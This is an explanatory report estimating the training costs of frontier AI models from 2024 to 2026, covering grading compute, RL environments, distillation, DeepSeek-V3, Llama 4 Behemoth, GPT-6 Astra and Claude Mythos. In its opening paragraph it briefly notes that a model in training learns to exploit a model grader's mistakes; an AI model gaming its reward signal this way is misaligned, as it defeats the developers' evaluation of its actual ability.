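Grading can take as many chips as the training itself. *DeepTrans* (2025), which trained a model to translate, used 16 chips, 8 of them solely to run DeepSeek-V3 as the grader. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes runs that used a third to a half of their chips for scoring. An estimate based on the size of the trained model and the number of tokens it wrote would leave out all of this grading. DeepSeek kept the cost down by using answer keys and tests for reasoning problems. It avoided model graders there partly because retraining them takes a lot of computing, but mainly because the model being trained learns to exploit their mistakes.

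Tasks and environments cost money before any training starts. Pretraining could draw on the internet, but SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* notes that developers have to build most RL tasks from scratch. An environment for a coding agent, for example, needs a working copy of some software, a problem to solve in it and a reliable way to check the solution. xAI describes a "massive data collection effort" for Grok 4, which extended the checkable problems from mathematics and code to many other fields, but doesn't say how much it cost.

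Developers can reuse a task to train several models, so its cost, unlike that of chip time, doesn't belong to any one run. But once a model solves a problem every time, all its attempts get the same score and it learns nothing more from that problem. ScaleRL drops any problem that the model has come to solve at least 90 percent of the time. More capable models therefore need a steady supply of harder tasks, and Epoch AI considers the speed at which developers can build environments one of the probable limits on RL growth.

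Human labor also adds to the cost. DeepSeek had human annotators check the rewritten reasoning examples it used for fine-tuning, but its table of training costs covers only GPU-hours. Grok 4's training covered a much larger range of subjects, so the bill for experts to write and check problems could be substantial. It would count as a development cost, like staff pay, rather than as part of the final run.

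The hardest cost to assign is that of other models that supply training data. DeepSeek made about 800,000 fine-tuning examples, averaging about 5,400 tokens each, in 5,000 GPU-hours. This took so little computing only because the first round of reinforcement learning had already produced a model that could write them. Nvidia used examples from R1 to train Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and Microsoft used examples from OpenAI's o3-mini to train Phi-4-reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning's reinforcement learning cost a few hundred dollars, but it depended on a much larger investment by another company.

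Two models can each depend on the other. R1 started from V3's base model, but according to the V3 report that Willison quotes, DeepSeek used R1-series models to improve the reasoning of the released V3. Adding the full cost of each model to the other would count the same computing time twice. The simplest rule is to include the hours spent generating a run's training data but exclude the cost of training the model that generated it. But if a developer trains a large model solely to teach a smaller one and never releases it, this rule makes the smaller model look far cheaper than it was, and the cost of training the large model appears only in the company's total spending on R&D compute.

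## Why most leading models of 2024 and 2025 cost less than the largest runs

GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 each cost several hundred million dollars to train, but many competing models cost far less. In 2024 and 2025, the best models often came from developers that did not have the most expensive runs.

### Leading models on modest budgets

Anthropic has given the most direct evidence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. Anthropic released that model in June 2024, and seven months later Amodei still considered it well ahead of DeepSeek's V3 at real-world coding. He added that its training did not involve a larger or more expensive model, which rules out the hidden cost of an unreleased teacher model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025,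 also cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The company also said that it would not count the model as a 10^26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger.

"Cost" is not defined in either statement, but both roughly fit outside estimates of compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, $30 million buys 15 million H100-hours, which yield 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 30 percent utilization. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $67 million at the same price and utilization. Anthropic may have had cheaper chips or higher utilization, or the estimate may be too high, as benchmark-based estimates tend to be for efficiently trained models.

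Most other leading models were on a similar scale. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Training with three times GPT-4's compute would cost about $120 million at 30 percent utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. Growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied compute by 56 in the two and a half years between GPT-4's release and September 2025. Exceptions included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI estimates used seven times GPT-4's compute, though it labels that estimate "speculative".

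Each whole-number version of GPT before GPT-5 had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, but GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, broke that pattern. Transformer calculates that following it would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, which would cost $1.9 billion on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, though it gives no FLOP figure. If so, GPT-5's final run probably cost less than the $390 million estimated for GPT-4.5, and possibly far less. However, Epoch AI thinks the experiments behind GPT-5 made its total development compute higher than GPT-4.5's.

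### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's Behemoth shows that a very large model could also fall behind. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) previewed the model that April, while it was still in training. It is a mixture of experts with nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. Meta reported that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several science and mathematics benchmarks.

Meta disclosed enough about Behemoth for an unusually good cost estimate. With 30 trillion training tokens, the rule of six gives 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reported a speed of 3.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s per GPU on 32,000 GPUs, so pretraining would have taken 37 million GPU-hours, or 48 days, and cost about $74 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The main uncertainty is the number of tokens, because Meta said only that its data came to more than 30 trillion. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) suggests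 that Behemoth needed three to four times the 15 trillion used for Llama 3.1 405B, which would raise the cost to between $110 million and $150 million.

Behemoth therefore had many parameters, but its training cost was far below the record. The forum discussion *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* points out that Meta should have had at least 100,000 H100s by then, three times as many as it used.

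Meta never released the model. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that engineers were struggling to improve it substantially. The New York Times later reported that Meta had finished training it but held it back because of poor internal results, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*. By August, Meta's new AI team had abandoned Behemoth and started from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025), which also cites the Times.

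| Model | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.6 | A few tens of millions |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 | A few tens of millions |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | 2.5 | $74 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 11 | $390 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 24 | $490 million |

Patel and colleagues blame Behemoth's failure on how Meta trained it. To save memory, Meta divided long texts into blocks and limited the model's ability to use information from earlier blocks, which hurt its reasoning whenever a chain of thought ran past the end of a block. Partway through the run, Meta also changed how the model assigned tokens to its experts, and it switched from public web data to data from its own crawler before it had learned to clean it properly. Meta adopted some design choices without testing them properly at small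 scale.

This makes Behemoth weak evidence that extra compute doesn't help. It had only 37 percent more compute than Llama 3.1 405B, so even a perfect run would have gained little from scale alone, and these mistakes could easily have cancelled the gain. Meta's next attempt suggests that the training method mattered a lot. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta's rebuilt pretraining method could match Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller model in the same family as Behemoth, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta calculated this from a scaling law fitted to small models.

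### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek-V3 cost far less than any of these. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks its widely quoted cost into three stages:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

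The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total isn't a record of what DeepSeek paid. DeepSeek trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s in just under two months, and the total covers only that run. DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and small-scale experiments on the model's design and data. It also excludes staff pay and the cost of training the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek used to improve V3.

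The GPU-hours are believable. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at six FLOP per parameter per token. To finish in 2.66 million GPU-hours, the chips would have to run at 35 percent of their 16-bit peak, an ordinary rate. This shows that the published numbers are consistent with each other, but not that they are all true. Amodei, who accepts the $6 million for the sake of argument, notes that outsiders can check the size of the model but not the number of tokens.

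The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 leaves out costs much larger than the run itself. Amodei cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. That many chips would supply 438 million GPU-hours in a year, and V3's run used the equivalent of 0.6 percent of that. The figure covers only one final run, so it isn't comparable with the billions that American companies spend on all their work. Amodei points out that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of its American rivals.

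A fairer comparison is between the final training runs of V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama's run took 30.84 million H100-hours, 11 times V3's total, and rates Llama's performance as comparable to V3's or worse. At $2 an hour, Llama's run would have cost $62 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. The two models trained on about the same number of tokens, but Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, 11 times as many as V3 used.

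Amodei argues that even this saving was normal for the industry. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year, and that V3 is about a factor of two behind the leading American models. By those estimates, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. Eight times $5.6 million is $45 million, which is in the range he gave for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei runs a competitor and wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips, and the fourfold rate is his own guess. But the Llama comparison is also evidence of a large saving from known techniques.

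The record is the cost of the most expensive run, so it can keep rising even when a model as cheap as V3 appears. A more efficient method reduces the cost of matching an old model, but its effect on the largest budgets depends on how developers use the savings. Amodei expects them to spend the same amount or more to train better models. That assumes a better model is still worth the extra expense, which seemed doubtful given the small runs of 2024 and 2025.

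### Post-training was the better buy

Epoch AI attributes these small runs mainly to the low cost of post-training. Post-training started at about 1 percent of pretraining's compute, so tripling it cost about a hundredth as much as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI judges that, with the methods introduced around September 2024, tripling post-training compute improved models at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. A developer would therefore spend on post-training first.

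Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods could reduce the pretraining compute needed by roughly a factor of ten. In its GPT-4.5 illustration, this lowers the assumed pretraining cost from $200 million to $20 million.

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Epoch AI fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary GPT model would have needed to match o1, a reasoning model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, which o1 was probably built on. Other benchmarks, and a similar comparison between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, gave anything from no saving in compute to a hundredfold saving, with a central estimate of about tenfold.

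Epoch AI considers this estimate uncertain because the curves have few data points and some models may have seen the benchmark questions in training. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The method also ignores other efficiency improvements, so the true saving could be larger. The benefit of reasoning also depends on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing.

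The main caveat about training costs is that reasoning models also think for longer when they answer. Based on the Claude models, Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Because the gain is a multiplier, half of a tenfold gain is the square root of ten, or about three. So the training alone replaced perhaps three times the pretraining compute, and the developer pays for the rest whenever a customer asks a question.

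The explanation holds even if the factor is less than ten. Replacing two-thirds of a $200 million pretraining run would save $133 million, many times what the early reasoning methods cost. But the explanation doesn't show why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, whose pretraining it had already paid for.

### Time pressure and experiments

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't have time to get reinforcement learning right on a larger model. It takes longer than on a smaller one because every experiment requires the model to generate many attempts, and a larger model generates them more slowly and at greater cost. In Epoch AI's account, OpenAI couldn't wait because Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023.

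The dates support this. GPT-4.5 probably took about four months to pretrain and came out about five months later. GPT-5 came out less than six months after GPT-4.5, so a larger run that began after GPT-4.5's release would not have been ready for GPT-5's August release. OpenAI could have started one earlier, but it would have known less about whether the method worked before GPT-4.5 was finished.

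Developers also have good reason to experiment before they commit to a large run. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted by Transformer, said that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits a large amount of compute. GPT-4.5 illustrates the risk. Patel and colleagues report that OpenAI used its own code to test the model and saw promising results, then discovered partway through that some of this code was copied from public sources and the model had memorized it.

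Time pressure explains GPT-5's lower cost better than it explains the whole period. The explanation is Epoch AI's inference from outside OpenAI, and it doesn't account for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic trained in early 2024, before reasoning methods were available.

### The cost of serving large models

A larger model costs more each time someone uses it. Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens has used as much arithmetic on answers as on training once it has generated 45 trillion tokens for customers. Reasoning uses more tokens per answer, so a model reaches that point after fewer answers. In Epoch AI's tests, extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

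GPT-4.5 fits this explanation, since OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o and soon withdrew it from developers. But high serving costs don't necessarily stop a company from training a large model, because it can then use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the large one, and release the small model. Meta used distillation with Behemoth, whose outputs helped train Maverick. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI could have done the same, and is therefore unsure how much serving costs mattered for GPT-5.

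Hardware limits made the problem worse. Stored in 8-bit numbers, Behemoth's 2 trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 25 chips, and a standard server holds only eight. The model therefore has to be split across several servers, which exchange data over slower links for every token. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell chips with fast links and has about 13 terabytes of memory, enough for a model several times Behemoth's size. Until developers had many of these systems, big models were slow and expensive to serve and to train with reinforcement learning.

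If this was a major constraint, larger models should have appeared as the new systems spread. They did in 2026, but total chip supply also grew over that period, so the timing doesn't show which change was responsible. The shortage also can't have been total, because OpenAI kept GPT-4.5 available to ChatGPT subscribers for 16 months.

### Limits on data

Larger runs need more text, and good text is limited. If a developer increases parameters and tokens in equal proportion, ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times as many tokens. Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough pretraining data for a run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4. Developers can generate synthetic text with existing models, but Epoch AI expects training on it to change how performance improves with scale.

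A shortage of data can't explain most of the small runs, however. OpenAI and xAI found enough data for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, which used several times as much compute as the typical leading model. Meta more than doubled its training data between Llama 3 and Llama 4, and its difficulties came from cleaning the new data, which takes time and skill, rather than from running out. Data is a more plausible limit on the next hundredfold increase in compute than on the runs of 2024 and 2025.

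### Had pretraining stopped paying?

Some observers drew a simpler conclusion from the same events, that spending more on pretraining no longer made models much better. Their evidence came from the companies that tried it. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI reportedly found it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Grok 4 used more compute than any other known model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer. OpenAI, which knew its own results better than outsiders did, then chose a smaller run for its next flagship.

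Benchmark trends seem consistent with this. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capabilities. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

The claim can mean that more pretraining no longer improves a model, or that it improves a model less than the same money spent elsewhere. The evidence for the first, stronger version is poor. Scaling laws have always predicted that each further gain takes a multiple of the previous budget. In Amodei's hypothetical example, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. A moderate gain from a tenfold increase in spending is therefore what the laws predict, and GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were at or above the level expected from the Llama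 3 trend. The gain of 6 points a year for models without reasoning also shows continued progress, though some of it came from better methods rather than more compute.

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, defends pretraining by calling the pause in scaling it temporary. In his view, reasoning still offered cheap gains, and pretraining would become attractive again once further gains from reasoning also required tenfold increases in spending. This implies that pretraining was the worse investment in the meantime.

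Grok 4 is harder for defenders of pretraining to explain, because it combined a very large pretraining run with a large amount of reinforcement learning. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result instead of finding better algorithms. He may be right, but a defender can blame any disappointing large model on its training method. A fair test would compare two models with equally good post-training that differ only in pretraining compute, but no developer has published one at this scale.

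Another explanation is that companies didn't have enough chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000. By one estimate, 44 percent of the company's compute went to serving customers, which leaves 280,000 GPUs for everything else. The run would have left at most 80,000 for experiments and all other training. Even with 200,000 GPUs, it would have taken three months in 8-bit arithmetic at about 32 percent utilization, or more than six months in 16-bit arithmetic at 30 percent.

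Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter also slowed, from roughly 6 times in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. To grow 5 times a year, record training runs need an increasing share of those chips, more efficient use of them or longer training times.

This explains well why there was no 10^27 FLOP run in 2025. It doesn't explain why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5, because another run with 63,000 H100s would have taken only about an eighth of OpenAI's GPUs. The low price of post-training and the lack of time explain that better. Both would make the slowdown in pretraining temporary, whereas if pretraining had really stopped bringing benefits, developers would not have scaled it up again once they had the chips.

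### The forecast that growth would resume

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that training compute would rise again and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. Its main reason was that post-training was growing too fast to stay cheap. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they couldn't sustain their rate of RL scaling for more than one or two years. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI acknowledged that shortages of good data or training environments could prove it wrong. Josh You was more cautious about size and did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

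Reports from 2026 support the direction of the forecast. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, on 23 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* describes it as OpenAI's first scale-up in pretraining since GPT-4.5, and mentions a new pretrained model from Anthropic, code-named Capybara. Meta said that month that it was developing models larger than Muse Spark.

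These reports don't show how much larger the new runs were. GPT-5.5 is not the model that Epoch AI's forecast named, and "first new scale-up since GPT-4.5" doesn't necessarily mean that it used more compute than GPT-4.5. Nvidia and OpenAI both said that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on a cluster of 100,000 GB200s, but SemiAnalysis says that this refers only to reinforcement learning. Multiplying the whole cluster by the length of pretraining would therefore overstate the cost.

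In August 2026, OpenAI said that it had temporarily slowed scaling. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and its largest planned frontier run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the growing risk of developing and testing more capable models internally, not to disappointing returns. Postponing that run would delay a new record for training cost, but it would not show that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains.

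## What the largest models of 2026 may have cost

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, weeks after saying that it had slowed its scaling. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described the model as the product of its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. There is less evidence about Astra's main competitors, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Google's Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, and Grok 5 from xAI, now part of SpaceX.

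In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. No newer estimate appears in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from mid-September to mid-November or in *Our latest work*, which runs to 3 December. But "largest known" depends on how quickly Epoch AI can gather evidence. The same summary put the largest known data center at 700,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the figure Epoch AI reported two months later.

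### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, Texas, on Nvidia GB200 systems, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Nvidia describes a GB200 cluster of 100,000 GPUs that completed several large training runs, so OpenAI must also have used it for other models. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI used the cluster for GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning but not its pretraining, the cost of pretraining must be added.

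A reasonable price for this hardware is $3.50 per GPU-hour. That is about $12 billion a year for 400,000 chips, and slightly below SemiAnalysis' April 2026 index of $3.68 for the similar B200. At $3.50, the full cluster costs about $250 million every 30 days. Six weeks of reinforcement learning on it would have cost about $350 million, but neither the actual length of that stage nor the hardware used for pretraining is public. GPT-5.5 may have cost more than GPT-4.5, but there isn't enough evidence here to establish that.

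More evidence is available for Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs but declined to discuss the model's size or architecture. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the chips as Grace Blackwells, the family that includes the GB200, and wrote that 400,000 GPUs were coming online next, according to The Next Web (2026). Both men had an interest in making the run sound large, but their statements agree with each other and with Nvidia's earlier account of a 100,000-GPU cluster.

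The interviewer also asked Brockman whether Astra had a new pretraining run, and he didn't answer directly. However, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under European Union rules, states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. Astra's cost therefore includes its own pretraining, whereas Grok 4 may have reused Grok 3's. The disclosure also covers later releases in the model's life cycle, so counting Astra's full cost again for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, would probably count the same pretraining twice.

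The disclosure is less useful for estimating compute. OpenAI selected the top bracket for text data, which is more than 10 trillion tokens. GPT-4, with its reported 13 trillion tokens, would have been in the same bracket.

The length of the run is the main unknown. OpenAI collected web pages until about May 2026 and some other data as late as 6 August, four weeks before the release, so training probably continued into August. Outside guesses put the start around January. The table uses 100,000 GB200s and shows how much the length matters:

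| Length of run | GPU-hours | Cost at $3.50 per GPU-hour | FLOP in 16-bit at 30% utilization | FLOP in 8-bit at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 144 million | $500 million | 3.9 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 100 days | 240 million | $840 million | 6.5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| 180 days | 432 million | $1.5 billion | 1.2 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

A run of more than 58 days would have cost more than the $490 million estimated for Grok 4. Astra is therefore a good candidate for the most expensive run, at perhaps $840 million, though $500 million or $1.5 billion would fit the evidence about as well. These are rental costs and can be compared with the $390 million for GPT-4.5. They are based on all 100,000 chips working on Astra throughout, so the true cost could be lower if OpenAI reached that number only for part of the run, as SemiAnalysis thinks happened with GPT-5.5.

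Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run bears this out. But the cluster was not much larger than those of 2025. Its 100,000 GB200s equal roughly 250,000 H100s, compared with the 200,000 xAI had for Grok 4. Any large increase in compute over Grok 4 would have had to come mostly from a longer run or more efficient use of the chips.

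It is also unclear what OpenAI counts as training. Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI, and Brockman told Stratechery that much of the compute went into safety and alignment. If the supervising models did not run on the same 100,000 chips, Astra cost more than the table shows. OpenAI also used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data, and the chip time for that adds to Astra's cost.

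### Working back from price and speed

The most visible evidence of what Mythos cost to train is the price Anthropic charges to use it. In April 2026, Anthropic offered a preview to selected organizations at $25 per million input tokens, five times its price for Claude Opus. The later version, Mythos 5, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Outside analysts use such prices to guess a model's size, and from that how much compute its training took.

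The cost of input tokens is easier to estimate, because a chip can process a whole prompt at once and spends most of its time on arithmetic. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. A current Blackwell chip running at 60 percent of its 8-bit peak of 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP an hour. If the chip costs $3.30 an hour, processing a million tokens with a model of 1.3 trillion active parameters costs about $0.80. At a price of $10 per million tokens, Anthropic's gross margin would be 92 percent.

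An analyst has to run this calculation backwards, from the price to the size, and that requires knowing the margin. The next step needs another assumption, the number of training tokens. A common choice is the ratio that gives the best model for a given amount of compute. For a mixture of experts that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time, one forum analyst arrives at about 120 tokens per active parameter by combining two papers. Meta's report on Llama 3 implies about 40 for a model that uses all its parameters, and a paper from January 2025 suggests that the best ratio is three times higher for this kind of mixture of experts. With *N* active parameters, the rule of six then gives:

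Training compute = 6 × *N* × 120*N* = 720*N*²

Because *N* is squared, any error in the size grows in the estimate of compute:

| Assumed margin on input tokens | Cost per million tokens | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $0.50 | 0.8 trillion | 4.8 × 10^26 |
| 92% | $0.80 | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 85% | $1.50 | 2.5 trillion | 4.3 × 10^27 |
| 70% | $3.00 | 4.9 trillion | 1.7 × 10^28 |

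Margins of 85 and 95 percent are both believable, and the compute they imply differs by a factor of nine. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to model size. The drop from $25 for the preview to $10 for Mythos 5 is more likely to have come from Anthropic obtaining better serving hardware or accepting a lower margin than from a smaller model. At a constant margin, the drop would imply that the later model took less than a sixth of the training compute. Astra has the same price as Mythos 5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, but the match probably reflects competition between the two companies more than the models' sizes.

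The speed at which a model generates text also limits how large it can be, because the chips reread its weights on every pass. A rack of 72 GB200s has about 14 terabytes of memory and needs 24 milliseconds to read all of it. If a model produces 80 tokens per second for each user, and three tokens per pass by guessing ahead, each pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. That is enough time to go through two racks in sequence if weights fill half the memory of each, which gives room for about 28 trillion parameters at 4 bits each.

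This is only an upper limit, and it applies to total parameters, whereas training compute depends on active ones. The hardware is usually a guess too. Between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic cut the price by two-thirds and the model became faster. The forum analyst inferred that newer chips were serving much the same model, while another participant concluded that the model had shrunk.

### A compute estimate for Mythos 5

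The most detailed public estimate for Mythos 5 comes from the same forum analyst, who put its pretraining compute at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and thought GPT-5.5 might have used a similar amount. That would be 2.6 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

The analyst's estimate starts from electricity. Leading AI companies had an estimated one to two gigawatts of computing each at the end of 2025, and the analyst assumed that one of them could devote 300 megawatts to pretraining. That is enough for about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Running them for three months in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization would give roughly 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which the formula above converts to 1.3 trillion active parameters. The analyst then checked this size against the price, which implies an overall margin of 88 to 89 percent on sales to developers, in line with SemiAnalysis' estimate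 of over 85 percent.

As the margin table shows, that check would not catch a large error. The estimate is a judgment about how much computing Anthropic could have spared in late 2025, and Anthropic may have used half or twice that amount. The estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning.

Even if the FLOP figure is exactly right, the cost depends heavily on the hardware and on how the developer used it:

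| Chips | Number format | Utilization | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 30% | 1.22 billion | $2.00 | $2.4 billion |
| H100 | 8-bit | 30% | 610 million | $2.00 | $1.2 billion |
| H100 | 8-bit | 40% | 460 million | $2.00 | $910 million |
| Trainium 2 | 8-bit | 40% | 690 million | $1.23 | $850 million |
| Blackwell | 8-bit | 40% | 180 million | $3.50 | $630 million |

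The costs in the top and bottom rows differ by nearly a factor of four. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic halves the cost, raising utilization from 30 to 40 percent cuts the remainder by a quarter, and moving from H100s to Blackwells cuts what is left by about 30 percent. Most of the gap therefore comes from arithmetic precision and utilization, which developers seldom disclose, and would remain even if everyone knew which chips Anthropic had used.

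The strength of any claim that Mythos 5 set a new cost record therefore depends on which row it uses. The model would have cost five times as much as Grok 4 at $2.4 billion, but only 29 percent more at $630 million, a difference well within the error of either estimate. The fourfold gap between the two Mythos 5 estimates is also more than a year's growth at even the faster of the two baseline rates, so the choice of one FLOP figure can determine whether costs look a year ahead of the trend or level with it.

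Part of the fivefold jump comes from comparing estimates made with different methods. The $490 million for Grok 4 is based on GPU-hours, and reaching its FLOP figure in those hours would require 57 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. Pricing Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP the same way as the top row gives $940 million. The cost ratio between the two models is then 2.6, the same as their compute ratio. Comparisons are safer when both estimates start from FLOP or both start from GPU-hours.

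The Trainium row may be closest to Anthropic's situation. Semafor reports that Claude was running on 1 million Trainium 2 chips in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of them served customers, but Anthropic used some for training in the evenings and paused those runs during the day, when customer demand rose.

If Anthropic pretrained Mythos this way, the length of the run is a poor guide to its cost. At ten hours a night, 300,000 chips would take about 230 nights to supply 690 million chip-hours, and about 770,000 chips would take 90. Each chip-hour may also have cost less than $1.23, because Anthropic needed the chips for its daytime customers anyway and many would otherwise have sat idle at night.

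### Gemini, Grok 5 and the capacity of Colossus 2

Google DeepMind credited more compute and organizational investment for its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score on an internal index of capabilities, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is evidence that a leading developer still got better results by spending more on computing, but it doesn't show how much more Google spent or whether the money went into pretraining or reinforcement learning.

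Estimating the cost of training Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 would take a chip count or a FLOP figure. Google's supply of TPUs is little help because it far exceeds what any single run needs. According to Epoch AI, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Some of that supply goes to other companies, including Anthropic, and Google needs much of the rest for its own products.

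Grok 5's developer owns the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, and its capacity suggests an upper bound on the model's training cost. Epoch AI estimates that capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Running all of it for 90 days would supply 3.24 billion H100-equivalent hours, which would cost about $6.5 billion at $2 per hour.

The true figure would be lower, because newer chips provide the same computing for less money. If Colossus 2 consisted entirely of GB200s, it would have about 600,000, and running them for 90 days at $3.50 per GPU-hour would cost $4.5 billion. Nvidia claims that GB200 systems deliver nearly twice the training performance per dollar of the H100's generation, which would lower the bound to about $3.3 billion. Nvidia sells both products, and the actual saving depends on what the buyer paid.

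A run that size would perform about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization, more than 18 times the figure for Grok 4. Grok 5 probably used much less. Epoch AI's capacity figure is for November 2026, and data centers of this size take about two years to build, so a run earlier in the year would have had fewer chips. SpaceX has also rented part of its capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2 to Anthropic.

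Even a company that keeps a site to itself seldom gives all of it to one run, because it has customers to serve and its researchers need chips to test methods for the next model. Stopping that work for three months would mean losing revenue and starting the next model with less knowledge of what works. Epoch AI finds that final runs take only a small fraction of R&D compute. OpenAI's GB200 cluster was completing several large runs before Astra.

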